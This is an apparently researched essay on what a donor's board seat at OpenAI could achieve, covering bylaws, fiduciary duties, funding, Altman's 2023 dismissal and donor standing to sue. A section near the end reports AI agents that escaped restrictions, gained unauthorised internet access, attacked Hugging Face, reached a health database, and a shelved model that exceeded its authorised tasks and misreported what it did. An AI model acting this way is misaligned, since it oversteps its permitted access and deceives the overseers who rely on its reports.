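A director can also influence what the board discusses. Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017, the board had to meet only once a year, but the president or any two directors could call another meeting, so Karnofsky needed just one colleague to join him. The board also needed every director's consent to act without a meeting. By withholding his, Karnofsky could make the others hold one, normally with at least 48 hours' notice, and hear his case before they could outvote him.

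The bylaws also let a majority of the board give most of its powers to a committee. If the board had formed a committee of Karnofsky and the other director who oversaw safety and governance, and given it the power to approve releases, Karnofsky could have vetoed any release, because both members would have had to agree. Open Philanthropy didn't say that the two had this power, and the full board could have changed the committee's membership. Still, one vote in two gives a director far more power than one in seven, so a donor negotiating for a seat should probably ask for a place on a committee like this.

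A director can threaten to resign. A public resignation would have hurt OpenAI if it valued Open Philanthropy's endorsement as much as the critic Hoffman believed. But a director who resigns loses the vote and the right to see the books. The duty of confidentiality may also prevent the director from explaining the resignation, which makes it easy for the lab to attribute it to a scheduling problem.

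### OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2023

Karnofsky joined a very small board. OpenAI's registration form lists only Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, an early manager, as directors. California received the form in August 2017, five months after Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so the list was probably out of date. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* uses tax returns and archived web pages to trace the membership from then until November 2023. The last column of this table gives the chance that any one director's vote decides the outcome if each of the others independently opposes management 10% of the time.

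| Date | Directors | Votes needed | Chance that one vote is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 6 | 4 | 0.8% |
| After Musk left, February 2018 | 4 | 3 | 2.7% |
| End of 2018 | 7 | 4 | 1.5% |
| End of 2020 | 8 | 5 | 0.3% |
| May 2021 | 9 | 5 | 0.5% |
| After July 2023 | 6 | 4 | 0.8% |
| After 17 November 2023 | 4 | 3 | 2.7% |

Karnofsky's share of the board's votes fell from one in four to one in nine as the board grew, without anyone trying to remove him. The 2016 bylaws allowed no more than seven directors, so the members must have raised the limit. A donor who wants to keep a fixed share of the votes would need a term that limits the size of the board.

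The larger board may nevertheless have been better for him. In February 2018 his three colleagues all worked at OpenAI. The people who joined later were mostly outsiders, who might have been readier to disagree with Altman: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley; Sue Yoon; Shivon Zilis; Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn (not the Hoffman who criticised the grant); and Will Hurd, a former congressman whose appointment OpenAI (2021) announced that May. (The records conflict on some of the dates. OpenAI listed Zilis as a director in March 2019, but she testified that she joined in 2020.)

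Toner joined in September 2021 and Karnofsky left that autumn, which kept the board at nine. Reid Hoffman left in January 2023, Zilis in March and Hurd in July. The remaining six couldn't agree on replacements, according to a press report that Willison discusses in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*.

Two of these departures gave the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 a majority. They would have been one vote short on the board of nine, but four votes were enough once Reid Hoffman and Zilis had left. Sutskever testified that proposing Altman's removal wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Loeber thinks the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. That director's vote couldn't have blocked it, because four is also a majority of seven, but the director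 might have talked the others out of it or warned Altman.

Sutskever testified that he discussed asking Toner to leave the board after she published her paper, and that at one point he supported it. If the 2016 rules still applied, removing her would also have required four of the six directors' votes. Even with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all in favour (Brockman's view isn't public), they would have needed McCauley or D'Angelo. This may explain why other directors' beliefs about what McCauley wanted mattered so much.

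### Whom the director works for

OpenAI was a Delaware corporation, and most of the relevant Delaware cases concern company directors chosen by investors. Delaware courts have settled that these directors owe their fiduciary duties to the company and all its stockholders, as the Delaware law firm Morris James explains in *Directors Designated By Investors Owe Fiduciary Duties to the Company* (2011). When the investor's wishes conflict with the company's needs, the director must put the company first. The firm also warns that conflicts are more likely when directors depend on the investor for their livelihood. Karnofsky was in a similar position, since he ran Open Philanthropy and OpenAI paid him nothing.

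This rule carries over easily to a nonprofit, because a donor has a weaker claim on a director's loyalty than an investor does. The investor at least owns part of the company. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so its directors have to serve its charitable purpose instead. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by opponents of OpenAI's restructuring, describes a "special fiduciary duty" to the nonprofit's beneficiaries and argues that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, not to build it. The letter is advocacy, not a court ruling, but if it is right, a director could oppose a very profitable product without showing that stopping it would be good for OpenAI.

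People can disagree sharply about what the duty requires. After the directors dismissed Altman, OpenAI's executives told them that the lab would be destroyed unless he returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but he didn't think these were such circumstances. Al-Sibai's *Fire Squad* reports that Toner recalled a lawyer telling the directors they would breach their fiduciary duties if they stayed and the company fell apart.

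When the lab's mission matches the gift, the director's duty and the donor's intentions usually call for the same decisions. Karnofsky could push for alignment research because he thought it would help OpenAI fulfil its mission, whether or not it also pleased Open Philanthropy. Since October 2025, the *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) has brought duty and intentions even closer on safety and security issues, by requiring the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company to consider only the mission on those issues, and not stockholders' financial interests. The directors still have to judge what the mission requires, and they may disagree with a donor about that.

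A director's duty to the lab can conflict with the donor's goals when those goals extend beyond the lab. Suppose a donor decides that another lab is safer and wants OpenAI's best researchers to move there. The donor is free to encourage them, but a director who helped would be taking staff from the organisation the director is supposed to serve. In negotiations over a new grant, the donor may want strict conditions, while the director should want the best terms for the lab.

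Zilis testified that Altman invited her to join the board (Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*), so she wasn't a donor's director in the sense used here, but her relationship with Musk raised the same problem. In February 2018, before she joined, she asked him whether to stay friendly with OpenAI "to keep info flowing". He told her to stay close and said he would try to recruit three or four of its people to Tesla. As a director, she didn't simply vote as Musk might have wished. California Insider reports that she came to share his worry that Microsoft had "captured" OpenAI, yet she approved multibillion-dollar deals with Microsoft in 2021 and 2023.

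### What the director may tell the donor

Delaware directors have a general duty to keep board information confidential, which may limit what a director can report back to the donor. Richards, Layton & Finger (2020), another Delaware law firm, notes that confidentiality becomes especially difficult when the stockholder that chose the director competes with the company or has different interests.

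Delaware courts have still been fairly generous to investors. In a 2013 case, *Kalisman v. Friedman*, the judge wrote that a stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as its director if everyone understands that the director represents it. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) points out that this appears to conflict with a 1993 decision, which treated passing on information as a breach of duty. The two decisions may be compatible because, according to National Law Review's *Must Designated Business and Corporate Directors Keep Secret*, the judge in the older case was discussing an affiliate of the stockholder that had elected the director, not the stockholder itself.

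Ten years after *Kalisman*, the company FairXchange tried to withhold legal advice about a merger from investment funds whose manager, Ira Weiss, had sat on its board. It also wanted the funds to destroy any privileged information he had given them. The judge refused both requests and cited an "implicit expectation" that such a director can share information with the investor, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Court Rules Director and Funds He Represented Were Joint Clients* (2023). Weil's *Representing a Portfolio Company* explains that Weiss couldn't avoid using what he knew when he managed the funds.

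The argument that a director has only one brain applies well to Karnofsky, who couldn't forget what he had heard at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to renew the grant. But Open Philanthropy held no stock, and the bylaws gave it no right to a director. Without that right, it looks more like the investor Carl Icahn in a 2024 case described by the law firm Duane Morris. Icahn's nominee won a board seat in a contested shareholder election, then gave confidential material to Icahn's funds, which used it in a lawsuit against the other directors. The court struck the material from the complaint.

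California courts may be stricter. In *Coley v. Eskaton* (2020), a nonprofit's director breached his duties by disclosing privileged information, even though a controlling member had elected him. Allen Matkins' *California And Vice Chancellor Laster Are 180˚ Apart* contrasts this with the FairXchange decision. The California case might not have bound Karnofsky, because OpenAI's bylaws specified Delaware law. But unlike most of the investor cases, it involved a nonprofit, as his situation did, although that nonprofit served its own members and was not a charity like OpenAI.

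A careful director would therefore assume that they need the lab's permission to pass confidential information to the donor. Morris Nichols, which also advises on Delaware law, finds no absolute ban on a director sharing such information with an investor's fund, but warns that the director could face a claim for breach of duty and the fund a claim for helping with the breach. The donor and the lab can agree in writing beforehand on what the director may report. Without such an agreement, the director may be able to tell the donor very little.

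A director takes an even greater risk by using confidential information to put pressure on the lab. In *Shocking Tech., Inc. v. Michael* (2012), a director wanted more board seats for investors who shared his aims. He gave confidential information to the company's only remaining potential investor and tried to discourage it from investing, hoping that a shortage of money would weaken management. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that he had breached his duty of loyalty. The court appears to have vacated that ruling in 2015, so it isn't a safe precedent, but a donor's director who quietly urged other donors to hold back their gifts would take a similar risk.

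### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI's 2016 bylaws allowed the lab to make a contract with an organisation that one of its directors also helped to run, if the director disclosed the material facts and a majority of the directors without a conflict approved the contract in good faith. Alternatively, the contract could stand if it was fair to OpenAI. A conflicted director could attend the meeting and vote, but the vote wouldn't count towards that majority. A renewal of the grant would probably have been such a contract. Directors also had to follow any separate conflicts policy, which may have been stricter.

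Karnofsky's personal ties were harder to deal with because most of them had nothing to do with contracts. He shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and later married Amodei's sister Daniela, who also worked there. According to a memo Sutskever wrote for the board in 2023, Dario Amodei had at some point wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Brockman was also a director for most of Karnofsky's time on the board.

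In the report discussed by Willison, three unnamed people said that a senior scientist and other researchers went to OpenAI's board and tried to have Altman removed before they left to form Anthropic. The scientist was evidently Dario Amodei, and the report dates this to 2021, when Karnofsky was still a director. If Karnofsky took part in the decision, he was judging a complaint from his brother-in-law. If he stepped aside, Open Philanthropy had no vote on what may have been the most important question of his term. It isn't publicly known which he did, or whether the board voted at all. His friendships probably helped him find out about problems, but they would also have made it harder for him to act on them.

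A board can choose to tolerate a director's conflict of interest. Brockman testified that after he learned Musk was the father of Zilis's children, other directors wanted to remove her, but he and Altman voted to let her stay because they trusted her to keep the conflict under control. They trusted her until Musk prepared to launch a competing lab, when she left the board.

### Karnofsky's departure and the question of a successor

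Karnofsky also left OpenAI's board because of a competing lab. He cited a potential conflict of interest, since his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Loeber found no announcement from the time and could date the departure only to the autumn of 2021, so it is hard to say how long Karnofsky stayed on the board while she was doing so.

OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment on 8 September and emphasised her expertise in AI policy. She had worked for Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy, and Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side* describes her as his successor. Loeber suggests that Karnofsky picked her, but he is speculating from their shared employer and his belief that the seat was permanent. A reader replied that the arrangement had expired after three years, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but couldn't have forced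 the other directors to accept her. This reply also goes beyond the published terms, because the three years on the grant page refer to the payments, and Open Philanthropy didn't say how long the seat would last.

The reader was probably right about the balance of power, though. Under the 2016 bylaws, a director's membership ended when the director left, nobody could transfer it, and the remaining members filled any vacancy. If Karnofsky was still on the board when Toner joined, he had one of nine votes on her election. Open Philanthropy had no published right to name a successor, and Toner wasn't obliged to represent Open Philanthropy.

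OpenAI's nonprofit has since appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano once advised Open Philanthropy, so a donor's former adviser can reach the board without a donor's seat, but a donor can't plan on that.

A nonprofit can reserve a board seat in its bylaws. The Open Source Endowment Foundation, for example, gives Konstantin Vinogradov the exclusive right to hold a founding director's seat for up to 15 years. A similar clause might have protected Karnofsky from colleagues who wanted to replace him. But it wouldn't have kept the seat for Open Philanthropy when he had to leave in 2021. Open Philanthropy would have needed the right to choose his successor.

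## How a lab's need for money and staff bears on a donor's wishes

Even a permanent board seat would not have kept Open Philanthropy important to OpenAI's budget. The grant provided a fixed $10 million a year, while the computing OpenAI wanted cost more every year. A lab in that position needs investors, customers, and staff who will accept part of their pay in shares. Any of them can leave, so the directors have to consider what might drive them away. The donor's director still has one vote, but overruling management becomes much riskier for the board.

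### How the grant became a small part of OpenAI's funding

In July 2017, four months after Open Philanthropy announced the grant, Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Greg Brockman that he wanted to increase OpenAI's stock of GPUs, the chips for training AI systems, from 600 to 5,000. He estimated that this would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run them over the next year. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered more than half of that. But Sutskever expected spending on hardware to grow exponentially. He thought a lab could eventually build artificial general intelligence with less than $10 billion of hardware, a limit 1,000 times Open Philanthropy's yearly contribution.

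Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had invested a total of $13 billion by 2023, according to GeekWire. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. In November 2026 it received the first $11 billion of another round, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

| Source of money | Amount | Multiple of the 2017 grant |
|---|---|---|
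| Open Philanthropy, $10 million a year for three years | $30 million | 1 |
| Microsoft, 2019 | $1 billion | 33 |
| Microsoft, total by 2023 | $13 billion | 433 |
| Funding round of March 2026 | $122 billion | 4,067 |
| First part of the round of November 2026 | $11 billion | 367 |

To match Open Philanthropy's 23% share of OpenAI's early donations, a donor to the March 2026 round would have needed about $28 billion.

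Large investors can also get better access than a donor's director. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports from the trial of Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft could place 20 engineers inside OpenAI under their 2023 agreement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that this would make one in ten of OpenAI's engineers a Microsoft employee. Karnofsky, the donor's director, had planned to visit about once a week.

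Investors' money is also limited. OpenAI wanted at least $30 billion in its latest round at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but it cut its target to $15–20 billion and accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Two investors quoted in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) put the valuation it first sought at $1.5 trillion. OpenAI also delayed its plan to list on the stock market. When investors hesitate, OpenAI has more reason to please them, and a donor giving $10 million a year can't make up the shortfall.

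### The argument over a for-profit company, 2017–2019

The founders began discussing a for-profit company soon after Open Philanthropy made its grant, which promised three years of funding. On 13 July 2017, Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit structure had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman said he and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later, he proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit research lab until the end of 2017 and become a for-profit business working on research and hardware from 2018.

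These messages come from a collection that OpenAI (2024) published while Musk was suing it. They are good evidence of what the founders wrote, but OpenAI chose which messages to include and blacked out parts, so important context may be missing. None of them names Karnofsky as a sender or recipient. He may have taken part in other conversations, or the founders may have worked out the lab's future without him.

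The founders disagreed mostly about control. Shivon Zilis, then a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, wrote that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60% of the company. He also wanted to appoint enough directors to initially control the company. OpenAI calls this a demand for absolute control, which goes somewhat further than Musk's own email. He wrote that his initial control would change quickly as the board grew, and that he needed at least 25% influence to be comfortable. He added that, in his experience, a single director's vote was basically never pivotal.

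On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him in sole control of artificial general intelligence. They also admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had been driving their decisions. They hadn't pushed harder on control because they "thought that our equity is good enough". This is unusually direct evidence that shares can affect people's judgement, even when the company doesn't yet have any business.

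Musk replied nine minutes later. He said they should either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would no longer fund OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

Musk was a much more powerful donor than Open Philanthropy. He supplied up to a third of the nonprofit's donations, was its co-chair, and could stop paying whenever he liked. His ultimatum seems to have worked for a while, since OpenAI didn't create a for-profit arm for another 18 months. But the lab found other money, and its donations fell by only about a tenth in 2018, even without the late pledge from 2017.

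In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that the people OpenAI was approaching had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". He also wrote that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay. A company could solve both problems by offering shares to investors and staff. But in the same email he called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool and said that, to keep it, the lab should try its best to remain a nonprofit.

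Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that its board was very weak. According to OpenAI, he proposed moving the lab into Tesla, his car company, but the lab's staff didn't want to work there. He left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, and OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

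Altman had told Musk nine days earlier that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. The nonprofit had little in reserve, so he was presumably counting on money that hadn't arrived yet. But OpenAI didn't have enough to compete with Google, and Open Philanthropy couldn't have paid for that, though it could have helped keep a small lab open.

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. It expected to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and wanted to offer employees shares like those at a start-up. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that limit would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter came before their financial interests.

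OpenAI let only a minority of directors hold stakes in the company, and only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. This could have given Karnofsky's vote more weight. At most three of the eight directors could hold stakes. If three did, and Karnofsky had no stake himself or through his family, he would have had one vote in five on these questions instead of one in eight. But the rule covered only particular decisions, such as payments to investors, and directors without stakes still had to consider whether investors would pay for the next, larger computer.

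### The dismissal of Altman in November 2023

The directors who dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 had the votes to do it, and no court ordered them to take him back, but they agreed to his return within five days.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Many of the employees also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. News reports at the time suggested that the dismissal had put the sale in doubt. At that price, an employee with 0.001% of the company held shares worth $860,000.

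Staff who left would also have had jobs to go to. Nadella offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any other employees who were leaving, and by 18 November Microsoft's lawyers were preparing the paperwork for a new company. Nadella testified that employees were already planning to quit and that he didn't want other recruiters to hire them. Luciano-Adams reports that Helen Toner testified that the offer made the employees' threats to quit much more credible and "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission.

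Invented numbers can show how the offer could have changed the directors' decision. Suppose they give OpenAI a score of 80 for serving the mission under a new chief executive, and 50 under Altman. If the staff move to Microsoft, where no nonprofit controls them, the score is 20. When the chance of the staff leaving is 20%, keeping Altman out has an expected score of 68, so the directors should do that. When the chance is 90%, the expected score falls to 26, so they should take him back. A director who cared only about a donor's intentions could have made the same calculation and voted for his return.

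It is hard to say how much the money mattered to the staff. Many may have been loyal to Altman, or angry that the board had explained so little. The board had said publicly only that he was not "consistently candid", and Nadella testified that he never got a more specific reason. Employees who left for Microsoft would probably have lost the share sale too, unless Microsoft compensated them. The directors might have kept more of the staff by explaining themselves better, but they would still have been asking people to risk a lot of money on the board's judgement.

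Microsoft had no seat or vote on OpenAI's board, but it influenced who joined next. On 21 November Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed candidates by text message. Nadella objected to two people with ties to Microsoft's competitors, and neither joined. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers was too risky, but Summers became a director anyway, according to GeekWire.

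Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. Bret Taylor, who became the new chair, said that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones. Both points are fair, but the outgoing directors chose their successors while most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to move to Microsoft. When asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. Adam D'Angelo is now the only director left from the board that dismissed Altman (Inside Philanthropy, *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation*, 2026).

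### The public benefit corporation of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI said that its 2019 structure put it at a disadvantage against competitors. According to Fortune (2024), it had just raised $6.6 billion but needed more, and its new plan would keep the nonprofit but end its control of the company. OpenAI abandoned the plan to end the nonprofit's control after opposition from charities and others, and talks with two state attorneys general.

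When OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation kept control of the new public benefit corporation. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

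OpenAI also removed the limits on investors' returns, which it had already weakened in its 2023 agreement with Microsoft. That agreement set a target of $92 billion for Microsoft's $13 billion investment, or about seven times the amount invested. This was far below the 100 times OpenAI allowed its first investors, but OpenAI had said the multiple would be lower for later rounds. However, the target would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in just under four years.

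David Schizer, the nonprofit expert who testified for Musk, said OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to meet everyone's targets under the 2023 terms. The nonprofit's own target was $6.08 billion, about 2% of the total, though it would also receive anything left after all the targets were met. If all the targets rose by 20% a year, they would total about $570 billion after four years, and the nonprofit's right to the remainder would be worth a lot only if OpenAI grew very quickly.

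The Foundation's 26% stake is more dependable, since it is worth something at any valuation. The nonprofit had about $14 million at the start of 2025 and about $167 billion at the end, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The $167 billion consists of $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, and is more than 1,200 times the roughly $135 million that OpenAI says it raised in donations as a nonprofit.

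A donor who wanted OpenAI to have money for charitable work should be delighted with the Foundation's stake in the company. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to influence how OpenAI developed AI, and the stake is less helpful for that purpose. If a decision to delay a dangerous model reduced the value of the Foundation's shares by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion. In a post quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), Taylor presents the link between the Foundation's wealth and the company's success as an advantage, because the Foundation will have more to give away if the company does well. The company's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' losses in safety decisions, but they will still know how large those losses could be.

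The two boards still overlap, with nine of the Foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, also voting on the company's board. The other two, safety committee chair Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, only observe the company's meetings, according to OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. The nine can therefore outvote Kolter and Christiano on the Foundation's board.

OpenAI says it gave the Foundation and the company overlapping boards to avoid fragmented governance. A Foundation director who also sits on the company's board should know more about what the company is doing. But when the Foundation reviews a decision by the company's board, most of the reviewers will have helped to make it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review of the restructuring, also raised concerns about David Vélez and Robin Vince, two chief executives of financial companies who joined both boards in 2026. Their companies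 are important enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website, which may give the two directors a conflict of interest.

### OpenAI's case for outside capital

OpenAI has made much the same argument for raising money since 2017. It thinks the best way to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone is to build it safely itself. That takes billions of dollars, and OpenAI believes only investors will provide so much. When Musk complained in 2022, Altman replied that OpenAI had seen "no alternative" to changing its structure, given the capital it needed. He added that the capped-profit structure let the board cancel all the shares if safety required it.

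The claim about money is well supported. Four years of donations came to only about 13% of Microsoft's first investment, and OpenAI's competitors belonged to some of the richest companies in the world. Musk himself wrote in emails that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year to be relevant.

It is harder to say whether the mission required OpenAI to build the most advanced systems. A smaller lab could have studied alignment and advised governments, although its researchers would have needed access to other labs' models to test their ideas on the latest technology. Critics who think OpenAI has sped up a dangerous race would have preferred a smaller lab. But Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI because it wanted to work with a leading lab. If OpenAI had turned investors away, Karnofsky might have had more influence over a much less important lab. He could therefore have supported the capped-profit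 company in good faith, and doing so may even have been what his donor wanted. It isn't publicly known how he voted.

OpenAI's need for capital in 2019 doesn't show that it needed to remove the limits on returns in 2025. It had raised $13 billion from Microsoft with limits in place, and $6.6 billion from investors in 2024 before it changed its structure. The $122 billion round came after it removed the limits, which is some evidence that ordinary shares helped. But by then investors were much more eager to fund AI companies, so OpenAI might have raised much of that money anyway.

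### When labs accept a commercial cost

A lab that depends on investors can still give up money for safety. Kolter testified in 2026 that OpenAI's safety committee had formally requested delays to two model releases and held up others by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of OpenAI's oversight, found this encouraging, though OpenAI hasn't published details of the delays.

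OpenAI accepted larger costs that September when it paused training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had its own AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

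During the pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model hadn't quite met the lab's standard for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous one on two safety evaluations.

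These tests seem to have found a real safety problem, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to delay. Few customers want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July, and another OpenAI model had got into an Australian health database. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Another incident could have driven away customers and brought stricter regulation. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just called for slower AI development, and a lab loses less by waiting if its competitors wait too.

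OpenAI was much less cautious before the attack on Hugging Face became public. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious behaviour by agents to one of its evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The attack came the following weekend. In August, after the attack became public, OpenAI slowed its training and promised new safeguards. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Publicity may not fully explain the change, because by then OpenAI also understood the danger much better.

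The September decisions probably cost OpenAI a good deal of money, but not enough to threaten it. The training pause was short, and OpenAI had begun releasing the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month, so it still had something new to sell. In November, investors valued the company 47% higher than in March. The published accounts of the pause and the shelved release quote the company and its safety staff and don't mention donor pressure.

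In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic had a public benefit charter and a trust to protect its mission, but still decided it couldn't promise to stop while its rivals carried on.

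One reasonable argument for the change is that a pause might do little good if less careful labs took the lead. But a lab loses least from a pause when it is well ahead, so Anthropic kept the part of its promise that was easiest to honour. A donor who gave because of the original pledge would have needed it in a contract to have much hope of enforcing it.

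## Whether a donor can enforce the purpose in court

Written terms protect a donor much better if a court will enforce them. A court will hear a donor's complaint only if the donor has standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim. American donors often lack it, even when a charity has clearly ignored their wishes.

### Who can sue a charity

Under the traditional American rule, a completed gift belongs to the charity, and the state's attorney general enforces its purpose on behalf of the public. The donor can sue only if the gift agreement reserved some right, such as the right to take the money back. In 1997 Connecticut's Supreme Court applied this rule to a foundation that had paid for scholarships at the University of Bridgeport. The university closed its nursing school, and the foundation complained that the scholarship money had gone into general funds. The court wouldn't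 hear the case because the foundation hadn't reserved a right to enforce the restriction.

The rule protects charities from being sued whenever a donor dislikes a decision, but it leaves the donor relying on an official who must also supervise thousands of other charities.

California law is more favorable to donors, at least according to Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge who heard Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In her January 2026 ruling sending the case to trial, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), she relied mainly on the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that courts often follow. Under the 1959 edition, being a donor wasn't enough to give someone the right to sue, but the 2012 edition lists donors among the people who can.

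California's courts had already let one donor sue before the new edition appeared. L.B. Research & Education Foundation had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, on terms that moved the gift to another medical school in the state university system if UCLA didn't meet the conditions. UCLA argued that only the attorney general could sue, but in 2005 the court let the foundation enforce its terms. OpenAI argued that the transfer clause made this case different from Musk's. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the money would have gone to another school, not back to the foundation, so the foundation's interest was much like Musk's.

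A board seat can give a donor another way to sue. In *Holt* (1964), a minority of an osteopathic college's trustees sued the majority, who wanted to turn it into a conventional medical school. The California Supreme Court allowed the suit. It wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public, but it reasoned that trustees are different because they are few and are responsible for running the charity. California law now expressly lets a nonprofit's directors sue over a breach of charitable trust. In 2023 the same court held that a director who has already sued can continue the suit after losing the seat.

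An outvoted director may therefore be able to sue when the donor can't. At OpenAI the director would have needed to sue quickly, because a majority of the board could remove a director without warning. The director's duty is to the lab, so the lawsuit would also have to be about OpenAI's charitable purpose and wouldn't help a donor whose wishes went beyond it.

### When a gift becomes a charitable trust

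A donor with standing still has to show that the lab held the money in a charitable trust, which means the lab was legally bound to use the money for a stated charitable purpose. In California, this requires property, a charitable purpose, and evidence that the donor intended to create a trust. The donor doesn't have to use the word "trust", but supporting the charity usually isn't enough.

In the Restatement's examples, a donor who gives a hospital $10 million for its general purposes makes an outright gift and creates no trust. Giving the same amount to support medical research does create a trust, even if the hospital was already doing medical research. Gonzalez Rogers used this example to reject OpenAI's argument that a donor must add something to what the charity already does. She thought a gift could have an enforceable purpose that matches the charity's mission, provided the donor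 had attached that purpose to the gift.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was for general support, so it looks more like a gift for general purposes. Open Philanthropy hoped to influence safety and governance, but a court could easily treat that hope as its reason for giving rather than a term of the gift. The California statute on charitable contributions wouldn't have helped much either, because OpenAI's declared purposes were broad.

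Open Philanthropy would have had a much better argument for a trust if the grant agreement had included a sentence giving the money "to support research on making advanced AI safe", though it would also have lost some of the flexibility it wanted.

### What Musk gave and what he said OpenAI had promised

Musk tested these rules after giving OpenAI about $38 million without a written contract setting out what it had to do in return. The money included quarterly payments of $5 million from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent up to September 2020. He left the board in February 2018 and paid just under $10 million of the rent after that.

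Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop OpenAI from restructuring while the case continued, because Musk hadn't met the high standard for such an order, but she offered him an early trial. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, about seven months before the verdict. A court may move too slowly for a donor who wants to prevent a change rather than get compensation for it.

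Musk said he had given his money on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI said he had simply made a gift for its general purposes. Musk had some support from the founders' early messages, in which they agreed that a foundation would own whatever they built and use it for everyone's benefit. The evidence for a strict promise about open source was weaker, since OpenAI's certificate committed it only to seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a trial was needed to decide whether Musk had attached the terms, because there was a genuine dispute about the facts.

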